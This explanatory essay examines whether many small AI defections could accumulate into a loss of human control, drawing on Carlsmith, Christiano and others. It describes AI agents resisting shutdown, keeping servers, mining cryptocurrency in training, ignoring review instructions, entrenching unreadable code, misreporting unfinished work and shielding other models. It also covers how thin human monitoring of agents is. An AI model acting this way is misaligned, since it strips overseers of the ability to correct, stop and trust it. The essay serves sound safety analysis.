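# Could many small defections by separate AI systems add up to a loss of human control?

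## What a minor defection is, and what losing control means

In writing on AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems. Most accounts describe a takeover by very capable systems. Some writers think people could also lose control through many small acts of disobedience by separate systems, none of which would matter alone. Others think such small acts would remain a nuisance however many there were. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few terms, which an invented case helps to define.

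Suppose an insurance company runs a thousand AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human intervention. One agent rented a server in March to reprice some old policies and never gave it back after finishing the job, so the company still pays forty dollars a month for it. Another was told to pass every large claim to a human reviewer, which slows its work, but it keeps settling those claims itself. A third wrote the program that calculates premiums in a way that only the agent can maintain, and staff cannot change a line without breaking something. All three had the information they needed to do otherwise. The other 997 work as the company intended.

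A thousand agents is now a modest number. The AI developer Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

Each of the three acts is a minor defection, meaning an act by an AI system against its instructions or its overseers' evident wishes, too small by itself to threaten human control. The definition includes evident wishes to cover cases like the premium program, where nobody at the company thought to forbid unreadable code. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Correction, the company's remedy, means detecting the defection, undoing its effects, and retraining, restricting or shutting down the system responsible. A defection's lasting effect is whatever remains after the act is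 over, such as a server still running or a dependence on one agent's code.

### Defection, error and misuse

Agents also make mistakes, and people also use them to do harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates mistakes from defections. A delivery company can lose a truckload of parcels because the driver skids on a wet road, or because the driver takes the truck across state lines and steals the load. The company fails to deliver either way, but the skidding driver has lost control of the truck, while the thief controls it well and uses it for his own purpose. An agent that makes a mistake is like the skidding driver, since it pursues the aim its users gave it and fails, whereas an agent that defects may be working perfectly well toward a different aim.

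In misuse, the unwanted purpose comes from a person. Chin and colleagues mention an espionage operation in which an allegedly state-backed group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into carrying out much of a cyberattack. The agent did roughly what the people directing it wanted, and the remedy is mostly to deal with those people.

These distinctions are often hard to draw from outside. The insurer's accountant, looking at the forty-dollar bill, cannot tell whether the agent lost track of the server, an employee told it to keep the machine running for a private project, or it kept the spare computing power to serve an aim it had picked up in training. Real events raise the same problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. It also describes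 a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before any such step. Both agents acted against their instructions, but the acts alone do not show whether either agent had an aim of its own or simply botched the task.

An obvious way to tell a slip from a defection is to repeat the instruction. An agent that had lost track of the server should give it up when reminded, while an agent with a use for the server might look for another way to keep it. This test works only if the agent behaves the same way under test as it does at work. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models such as "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately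 trained to be misaligned. Any count of defections will therefore probably include some slips, and may miss some defections that looked like slips.

Whether an AI system defected or made a mistake may hardly matter for the damage done in a single incident. Stix and colleagues treat misalignment and what they call "pure malfunctions" as equally possible triggers of a loss of control. The distinction matters more across many incidents, because defections may tend to leave an agent with more resources or less supervision, while there is no particular reason to expect this of mistakes.

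### Control as sensing, deciding and intervening

Much of the literature discusses losing control without defining control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no one can win it reliably. The definition starts from what people want to achieve, so control over machines is only one means among others. The insurance company is in control if it can decide, for example, to settle claims fairly within thirty days, and then mostly do it.

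Chin and colleagues argue that achieving a goal in a changing world requires a loop with three functions. *Sensing* gathers information about the situation, *decision-making* uses it to make a choice, and *intervention* carries the choice out. The loop then repeats, and sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again. At the insurance company, logs and audits provide the information, managers decide, and the interventions are instructions, changes of permission and, in the extreme case, switching the system off. Safety engineers use a similar model. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that acts on a process through actuators and monitors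 it through sensors, with the AI system inside the process.

The three defections weaken different parts of this loop.

The unreturned server weakens sensing because the company is now wrong about what its agents are using, and whatever runs on that machine may go unmonitored. One server is a trivial gap, but sensing can be limited even without it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

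The ignored instruction weakens the managers' ability to intervene. They saw a problem and made a decision, but the decision had no effect. Barrett and colleagues' scenarios for loss of control include a system with its own goals that complies with a control action only when complying does not interfere with those goals. Such a system may obey nearly every instruction, because most don't conflict with its goals. Its record of obedience is then poor evidence of whether it would obey one that did, including an instruction to stop.

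The premium program weakens decision-making in a way that is easier to miss. The managers can see the program and can switch the agent off this afternoon, but the company may then be unable to change its premiums for months. Chin and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which an organisation buys an AI system at great expense, later wants to change its goals, and finds that replacing the system would cost too much. Entrenchment is the state in which users keep the formal right to remove or change an AI system, but doing so would cause more expense or disruption than they will accept.

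This assignment of acts to functions is a little too neat. An unmonitored server might also give an agent somewhere to keep running after a shutdown, which would weaken intervention as well. Chin and colleagues concede that the functions blur in practice.

A working loop also needs enough capacity, which Chin and colleagues discuss as requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heater with a working thermostat still fails in a blizzard if it cannot produce enough heat. The number of disturbances matters as well as their size. A company that can handle any single request for information may miss its legal deadlines when a thousand arrive together. The parts of an organisation also need goals that fit with those of the whole, at least where the two overlap. A delivery company has reason to worry if a truck driver wants to own the parcels, but not if he wants to learn the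 guitar.

On this account, control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The insurer has lost control of one server and one review procedure but still controls its business. Chin and colleagues add that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI system gaining it. If they are right, a loss of control through small defections would not require any defecting agent to end up in charge of anything.

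### Three degrees of loss

Official and quasi-official definitions of loss of control differ on how serious a situation must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this could cover the agent that ignores its review instruction. The International AI Safety Report counts only systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", and nothing at the insurance company is close to that. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition of the three, which includes any system that departs from rules its operators have set.

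Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to bring order to this by reviewing 130 works on the subject. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They charted those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and used the chart to derive three degrees of loss of control.

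A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Their examples are the deleted database and Operator's unrequested purchase. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

A *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. One example in the *Playbook* is RAND's "CyberChain Reaction" scenario, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, and although the AI resists removal, they slowly recover. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this class. When it was published, the *Playbook* identified no real event on this scale. A year later Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, wrote that 2026 had brought the first series of real bounded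 incidents, all of which began with systems that AI companies were running internally.

A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example is human extinction, which accounts for the remaining four scenarios.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, although they allow that some may be early warnings of something worse. They also leave out disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its future, because they find it too uncertain to quantify. People could be disempowered in this way and still survive in good health. Any account of many small defections has to include disempowerment, because an accumulation of small losses seems more likely to lead to it than to sudden extinction.

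With that amendment, the question is whether many deviations can amount to a strict loss. We can't read the answer off the chart, because each point represents one scenario. Adding up the damage doesn't help much either. Fourteen hundred deviations that each cause a million dollars of damage would reach $1.4 billion, the threshold for bounded loss, even though each one might have been easy to stop. Severity therefore adds up, but it is much less clear whether persistence does. Stix and colleagues can't separate the two because they use the same dollar estimate for both axes. They do call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost.

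### Acting together and acting alike

Chin and colleagues give two examples of how losing parts of a system can mean losing the whole. A delivery company that loses one truck sends another, but a company that loses most of its trucks in an earthquake can no longer deliver on time. The *Titanic* could have floated with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the collision opened five. In both examples a single cause damaged many parts at once, which may not be true of AI agents that misbehave in different companies for different reasons. So it matters how the defections are related.

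Coordinated systems act on a shared plan. The insurer's agents would be coordinated if the first offered its server to the other two and all three used it to hide their work. Correlated systems act alike because of a common cause, whether or not they communicate. If the three agents are copies of one model, and its training rewarded finishing quickly above all else, each may drop whatever slows it down. Uncoordinated systems have no shared plan, but they can still be correlated, so two agents that have never exchanged a message can fail in the same way in the same week.

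Defections by separate systems could have several common causes. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault in one developer's models could appear in many firms at once. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents which help to build their successors could pass on the misalignment, so that different generations of systems would also share a cause. Another possible cause is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final aims have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference.

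The two views disagree about whether many minor defections by separate AI systems could together carry humanity past a decisive threshold, a point after which humans can no longer restore control by any means open to them. The accumulation view is that they could, while the nuisance view is that uncoordinated minor defections remain a recurring but limited problem and never cross that threshold.

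## The case that small defections add up

Writers who think small defections could add up to a loss of control mostly present this as part of a wider argument about AI systems that seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), gives the best-known version of that argument. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them.

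Carlsmith argues from six premises about the years to 2070, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The first two are that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of the systems in use will seek power because of faults in their objectives, "collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage". The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will scale "(in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe, roughly a drastic loss of what the human future could be worth.

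The premises about damage and scaling don't specify how many systems take part or whether they share a plan. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a single system or from a million incidents of a million dollars each. On disempowerment, Carlsmith compares humans with chimpanzees, which have little say in what happens to them even though no one person or institution rules the world. Humans could end up in the same position among many competing AI systems.

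Carlsmith also argues that the misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems "can add up to catastrophe" without any single system being the cause. A company that deploys a slightly risky system takes the profit while other people bear most of the risk, as with carbon emissions. Each decision may add very little danger, but many companies make similar decisions. He doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they have not abandoned safety, perhaps because regulation and legal liability stop them.

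Carlsmith puts the scaling premise at 40 per cent. He points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to respond. But a world that had suffered so much damage would already have mishandled many warnings. Carlsmith thinks such a world might still start to respond well, though he calls its prospects dire. The probabilities he gives his six premises multiply to about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative.

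The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
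| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It scales to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, but they were much less worried about the consequences. Their medians imply about a 10 per cent chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 and about a 0.5 per cent chance of disempowerment. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about whether people would contain the trouble once it began. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the lower figures, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions.

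Neither column gives a probability for the accumulation view. The scaling premise also covers a single system that escapes and seizes power, so small defections can account for only part of the 40 per cent or the 5 per cent.

### Global vulnerability

Much of the older writing on AI takeover assumes one system with a *decisive strategic advantage*, or enough technological superiority to dominate the world by itself. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats this as the extreme case of a broader situation he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition when its hold on power depends on some combination of AI systems choosing not to seek power and people successfully limiting those systems' options.

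Vulnerability here depends on what could happen. If only the insurer's security controls prevent its agents from emptying its accounts, the insurer is vulnerable even if no agent ever tries. That vulnerability is local, and the company could probably learn from a failure and recover. A global vulnerability puts human power as a whole at stake. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some form of global vulnerability.

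In an appendix, Carlsmith sorts these conditions by what it would take for power-seeking to succeed. An attempt may be almost certain to work or may only have a real chance. This affects motives, because a system that is nearly sure of success can ignore the consequences of failure. One system acting alone may be enough, or several may have to act. Several systems may work together, which in his usage they can do without communicating if each correctly anticipates the others, or they may go rogue independently.

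In his example of independent action, company A's most advanced model goes rogue, and people ask company B's model to help stop it. Company B's model then goes rogue too, for its own reasons, without helping the first model or expecting help from it.

The same could happen wherever people rely on some powerful AI systems to keep others in check. The systems might each "go their own way", as Carlsmith puts it, and stop working for the humans who instruct them. He thinks this is harder to avoid than a single dominant system, because the best protection against one dominant system is the presence of other powerful ones.

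Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts an uncoordinated loss of control has to explain why all the relevant systems are misaligned and why they all go rogue within the same period. If years pass between failures, people have time to correct the first. He suggests that a war, a natural disaster or one system's visible attempt to go rogue might change many systems' incentives at once.

Carlsmith has in mind systems that go rogue outright. Timing is less of a problem for minor defections, because their effects can last. Suppose an agent at one firm keeps a server in March, and an agent at another firm makes itself irreplaceable in October. If neither firm reverses what its agent did, both effects are still there in November, even though the two acts never coincided. This reasoning requires the extra assumption that the effects last, because an effect that somebody reverses in April adds nothing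 to an act in October.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Carlsmith nor Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose work Carlsmith draws on, lays out the cumulative argument step by step. The reconstruction below combines claims that one or the other makes, and in places it goes further than either.

1. Many separate AI systems have some motive to defect.
2. Each defection is too small to provoke a full response.
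3. Some defections have lasting effects.
4. Correction does not grow as fast as defections do.
5. There is a decisive threshold, and the accumulated effects can reach it.

If all five are true, the accumulation view follows.

**A motive to defect.** Carlsmith derives the motive to defect from instrumental convergence, which he expects in planning systems with faulty objectives. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) adds that training may fail to weed out systems that want influence, because they will perform well in training as a way to get it. Christiano says he doesn't know how common such systems would be.

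An agent with a motive to defect may not act on it. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith considers an employee deciding whether to steal from her company through its payment system. In his framework, her choice depends on her chance of success, what happens if she fails, her scruples about the steps involved, and how satisfied she is with the honest alternative. A small defection may tempt an AI agent because the consequences of failure are minor, although success gains little too. The premise would be false if most agents cared only about finishing the next ten minutes' work, or if training left them firmly unwilling to deceive. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want done have short horizons.

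Some misaligned behaviour also seems unlikely to accumulate. Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not gathering resources or resisting repair.

**A muted response.** Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to look as harmless as possible at first, and he expects people to put off expensive precautions until they get a clear warning. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. The premise holds only if institutions deal with incidents one at a time, as the insurer does if it cancels the server and closes the ticket.

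The premise would be false if small incidents regularly led to large reforms. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws and international agreements after serious AI failures. Nuclear power is a precedent, since the United States and other countries cut it back after well-known accidents, plausibly by more than they should have. But those accidents were not minor, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to incidents as small as those involving forty-dollar servers.

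Christiano's account also raises a difficulty for the accumulation view. The systems he describes gain most of their early influence by being useful. They sell good services and give reasonable-looking advice, neither of which is a defection. Misaligned systems commit fewer small defections the more patient they are.

**Lasting effects.** Carlsmith comes closest to asserting this premise when he contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system might also actively try to spread and to avoid the people removing it. He imagines a system with so many backup copies that removing them all would require something as extreme as shutting down the internet, and people might decide to live with it instead.

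That would be a very large defection. The accumulation view needs some much smaller defections, like the insurer's unreturned server, to have lasting effects too. This premise could be true even if most defections had no lasting effect. But if routine maintenance, such as an annual audit or the replacement of old models, removes nearly all of their effects, the number of defections hardly matters. Carlsmith and Christiano offer less support for lasting effects at this scale than for any other part of the argument.

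**Correction that falls behind.** Suppose agents across the insurance industry improperly keep a hundred servers a month. If auditors find half of all the outstanding servers every month, the total never rises above two hundred. If the auditors can close only eighty cases a month, the total grows by twenty every month without limit. The premise requires some ceiling of this kind, or at least a capacity for correction that rises too slowly. (Auditors who always find half would also face a growing total if new cases kept increasing, but it would grow no faster than the cases did.)

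Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect correction to fall short. Penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems can better predict which acts people will notice, so visible warnings may become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings, which puts pressure on more careful competitors. He compares this to climate change, which kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s.

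Christiano compares the suppression of influence-seeking to an immune system, and argues that it works only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, suppression has to be automated too. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) therefore expects other AI systems to do most of the detecting and correcting. Automated monitors can multiply as quickly as the agents they watch. This would make the premise false if the monitors are trustworthy, but relying on untrustworthy monitors could ruin correction. Christiano says that optimistic accounts of the future also rely on good AI keeping bad AI in check.

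Christiano also asks what happens after a human penalises a system for a small failure such as disabling a server. Further training might produce a system that behaves properly, or one that makes sure nobody flags the failure. He finds it very unclear which to expect. The number of detected defections could fall in either case.

Christiano asserts that a point of no return will eventually exist, because societies will rely so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also involves a threshold. In it, AI-related disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down.

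Humans could lose control without visible destruction. In one of Christiano's scenarios, military leaders issue an order and their largely automated forces ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but their response runs into the same problem.

The argument also requires small defections to bring this point nearer, and they might not do so even if the point exists. In Christiano's story, much of the movement towards it comes from people's growing dependence on AI, which can grow because systems serve people well. The premise would also be false if people could always take back control, even with some hardship, for instance by disconnecting AI systems and running essential services by hand. In his 2023 talk Christiano guessed that people would probably be all right if every system then trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once. He was less confident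 about a future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and carry out most trades.

### How much the argument claims

The accumulation view is stronger than the claim that many small harms add up to a large one. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to an estimate that Carlsmith cites. That is sixteen times the damage in his premise, yet the pandemic did not leave humanity permanently unable to steer its future. Getting from large damage to a permanent loss of control requires his last three premises.

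The view also assumes less than a prediction that AI systems will revolt. No system has to want control of the world, know that the others exist or attempt anything that looks like a takeover, so the view's supporters don't have to explain how systems with different aims would strike a bargain. But a revolt would explain why the systems' actions all weaken human control, since that would be their purpose. Without that shared purpose, an agent that hoards servers and an agent that dodges reviews may have unrelated aims and may even get in each other's way.

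The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. Carlsmith warns that multiplying in this way can mislead, because people may treat premises as less correlated than they are. The premises about lasting effects and slow correction are clearly correlated, because a server that nobody monitors is a lasting effect and also makes the next defection harder to detect.

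## Three ways a small defection could have a lasting effect

Small defections can add up to a loss of human control only if some of them have lasting effects. A defection could give an agent a resource it can use again, preserve a fault that would otherwise have been corrected, or create a dependence on the agent that makes it hard to replace.

### Keeping resources

An agent can keep computing power, money, or the passwords and keys that open other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports one such case from the training of ROME, the team's coding agent, and describes how it came to light.

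Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. These included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the commands that caused it.

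The agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for mining. This took computing power away from the training and raised its cost. In another incident, the agent connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address in a way that could have let someone outside control the machine.

The mining was a defection, since the developers plainly didn't want it, but its aim is less clear. The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, but mined coins would not have helped the agent pass its coding tests. The team doesn't say whose account the coins would have gone to, how much computing power the agent used or whether it earned anything. An agent repeating a pattern from its training data could have left the same traces as one raising funds.

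Going by the team's account, little remained afterwards. The developers found the mining and wrote new training examples in which the agent completes similar tasks safely. To have a lasting effect, the mining would have had to go unnoticed, the proceeds would have had to stay somewhere the agent could reach again, and a later copy of the agent would have had to know about them. The last condition is hard to meet, because an agent usually keeps nothing from a finished task except what it saved in files or what training built into it. If no system could find the money again, the company's loss would not benefit any AI system.

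Some resources also last longer than others. A rented server may last only until somebody questions the monthly bill, and a stolen password works only until the company next changes its passwords. Money in an outside account could last for years, though an agent would probably find it harder to get.

Such remainders add up to a fairly small total. Suppose 10,000 companies each fail to notice one server that costs $40 a month. Together they lose $4.8 million a year, about a third of one per cent of the $1.4 billion at which, according to Stix and colleagues, a bounded loss of control begins. The servers would be far more useful as a single network than as 10,000 separate machines, but no agent controls more than one of them.

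To pool the servers, the agents would have to find one another, agree on a purpose and trust each other not to report the scheme. People would then face one large conspiracy rather than the many separate defections that the accumulation view describes. This seems to me the most serious objection to the idea that stolen resources add up.

A supporter can answer that the resources do harm even if the agents never pool them. An unmonitored server leaves its owner knowing less about its own systems, whether or not the other 9,999 exist. If an emergency forced all 10,000 companies to find out quickly what their agents were running, each would start with a wrong inventory. Pooling may also be easier for copies of one model than for unrelated agents, because each copy could anticipate what the others would do. But a wrong inventory handicaps the overseers, which is a much smaller effect than a gain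 in power for the agents. And to pool their resources, the copies would each have to arrive separately at the same scheme without discussing it.

### Avoiding correction

An agent avoids correction when it ignores an instruction to change its behaviour, continues after an instruction to stop, or does poor work that hides a fault. The problem that the correction would have removed then remains. Most of the experimental evidence concerns instructions to stop.

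The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their design. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they warned the model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

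In that version, the models had instructions to finish the problems but no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added that instruction to the user's message, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Clearer wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67 per cent, and wording that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 per cent.

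Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the strictest wording. The figures may differ because of where the instruction was placed. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, noticed that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

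The same participant re-ran part of the experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 trials, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. The participant then rewrote the instructions along lines suggested by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and o4-mini complied in all 100 new trials.

The DeepMind team argued that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous, because a model could not both finish the problems and accept shutdown. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting once the team told them exactly how to comply. They still did not resist when the team added that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable model. If the models had been trying to survive, that threat should have made them resist more.

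Palisade's explanation is closer to DeepMind's than talk of a "survival drive" suggests. Its researchers think the most likely cause of the resistance is that reinforcement learning has taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. They dispute that ambiguity fully explains it, because some models kept resisting after the instructions became clearer.

How long a model would resist depends on why it resists. A model that puts its task first has no reason to resist once the task is done, but many jobs never end. An agent that settles insurance claims would always have more to settle, so it could keep putting the next claim ahead of an instruction to stop for as long as people let it. A model that valued its own survival would be worse, because it would have reason to resist even when idle, and to resist retraining as well as shutdown.

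Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat Palisade's results as evidence of a threat to humanity. The maths problems involved no serious harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance to shutdown came from a single model, and further clarification could remove that resistance. He also argues that an agent may have several goals. Staying switched on would help with most of them, but a goal such as respect for human wishes could outweigh the rest, particularly if staying on would lead to catastrophe.

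The absence of serious harm matters less here, because the accumulation view is about ordinary tasks in which little seems to be at stake. His worry about relying on one task was reasonable, and newer experiments have covered more tasks.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into records of agents doing software work, then gave each record to a model to see what it did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator, which removed one source of ambiguity. In 63,000 tests of seven recent models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on real sessions between developers and agents.

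The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. Finally, they planted stop requests in files that an agent would read during its work, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
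| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With a signature check, most of these models nearly always stop. Their rates of failing to stop are far below Palisade's, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. The table also shows why developers can't simply train agents to obey every request to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely carried on when it should have stopped, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, so anyone who could add a sentence to a file might have halted its work.

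In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. On one coding task, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it, because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. This behaviour fits Palisade's idea of models that put the task first. On Terminal-Bench, models most often cited doubt about the request as their reason for not complying, though few of those that expressed doubt used the signature check.

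In the runs without a signature check, 77 per cent of the models' failures involved no refusal or request for delay, and the model carried on. An overseer who counted only open refusals would have missed most of the failures.

The lasting effect of many such failures depends on why they happen. If agents ignore 3.6 per cent of shutdown requests, 10,000 requests leave 360 agents running. If every failure were an independent accident, a second request to those agents would leave about 13 running, and a third would probably leave none. But an agent that ignored a request because it seemed suspicious will probably ignore the same request again. In that case repeating the request achieves little, and the overseer has to do something else.

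A company can usually revoke an agent's access or switch off the machine it runs on, without asking the agent first. Biyani and colleagues measured replies to a request and did not test whether a model could stop its operator from ending the session. The models in Palisade's tests did get past a shutdown mechanism, but that mechanism was inside the environment where they were working. If an agent ignores an instruction on the insurer's own computers, the insurer can therefore usually still stop it.

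People need to know of a reason to switch an agent off, and poor work can hide that reason. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early, claim to have finished, play down problems and make sloppy work look good. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, than when it was creative, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They were allowed to choose, so this was not a defection, but it suggests where an agent might cut corners if it had no choice.

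Auditing is often tedious, and its results are hard to check. If an agent skims the logs it is meant to audit, the faults it misses remain, including faults in systems it has no connection with. Models may also be reluctant to act against each other. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating a human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. An auditor with either tendency would leave faults uncorrected even though it gained nothing by doing so.

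### Becoming hard to remove

Suppose the insurer's pricing agent keeps maintaining its unreadable program. In the first month, staff could return to the old program with a few days' work. A year later, the old program no longer matches the company's policies, and the people who understood it have moved to other jobs. After five years, no one in the department has ever priced a policy without the agent. The effect of the original defection grows over this time even if the agent does its job and never defects again.

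Separate companies' dependence on their AI agents can add up without any contact between the agents, whereas a stolen server stays isolated unless somebody connects it to others. An insurer that wants to remove its agent can hire people from a competitor who still know how to price a policy by hand. If every insurer has let that skill lapse, there is nobody to hire, and no insurer can manage a removal that any one of them could have managed before.

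The insurer might ask another AI system to rewrite the program clearly. That could well work, but the company would then depend on the second system instead of the first. It may therefore be much easier to remove a particular AI system than to remove AI systems in general.

An obedient agent can produce almost the same dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this point, arguing that people could lose control without any defection. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI systems become better at these roles and cheaper to use, organisations that use them gain an advantage over those that don't, and people lose the influence they had from being needed.

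People would still have votes and laws, but these could weaken too. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to its citizens, and may write rules that speed up the replacement of workers. In this way, people's loss of influence in one part of society can cause losses in another. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary trends and incentives could drive this process to an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI.

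One objection is that somebody would still end up in charge. If AI systems do what their owners want, power passes to the owners. The result might be a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy, and dreadful for everyone else, but some humans would still be in control. If the systems don't do what their owners want, they are misaligned, and the danger is the familiar one of AI systems taking power. In either case, the idea that everybody loses control seems to add little.

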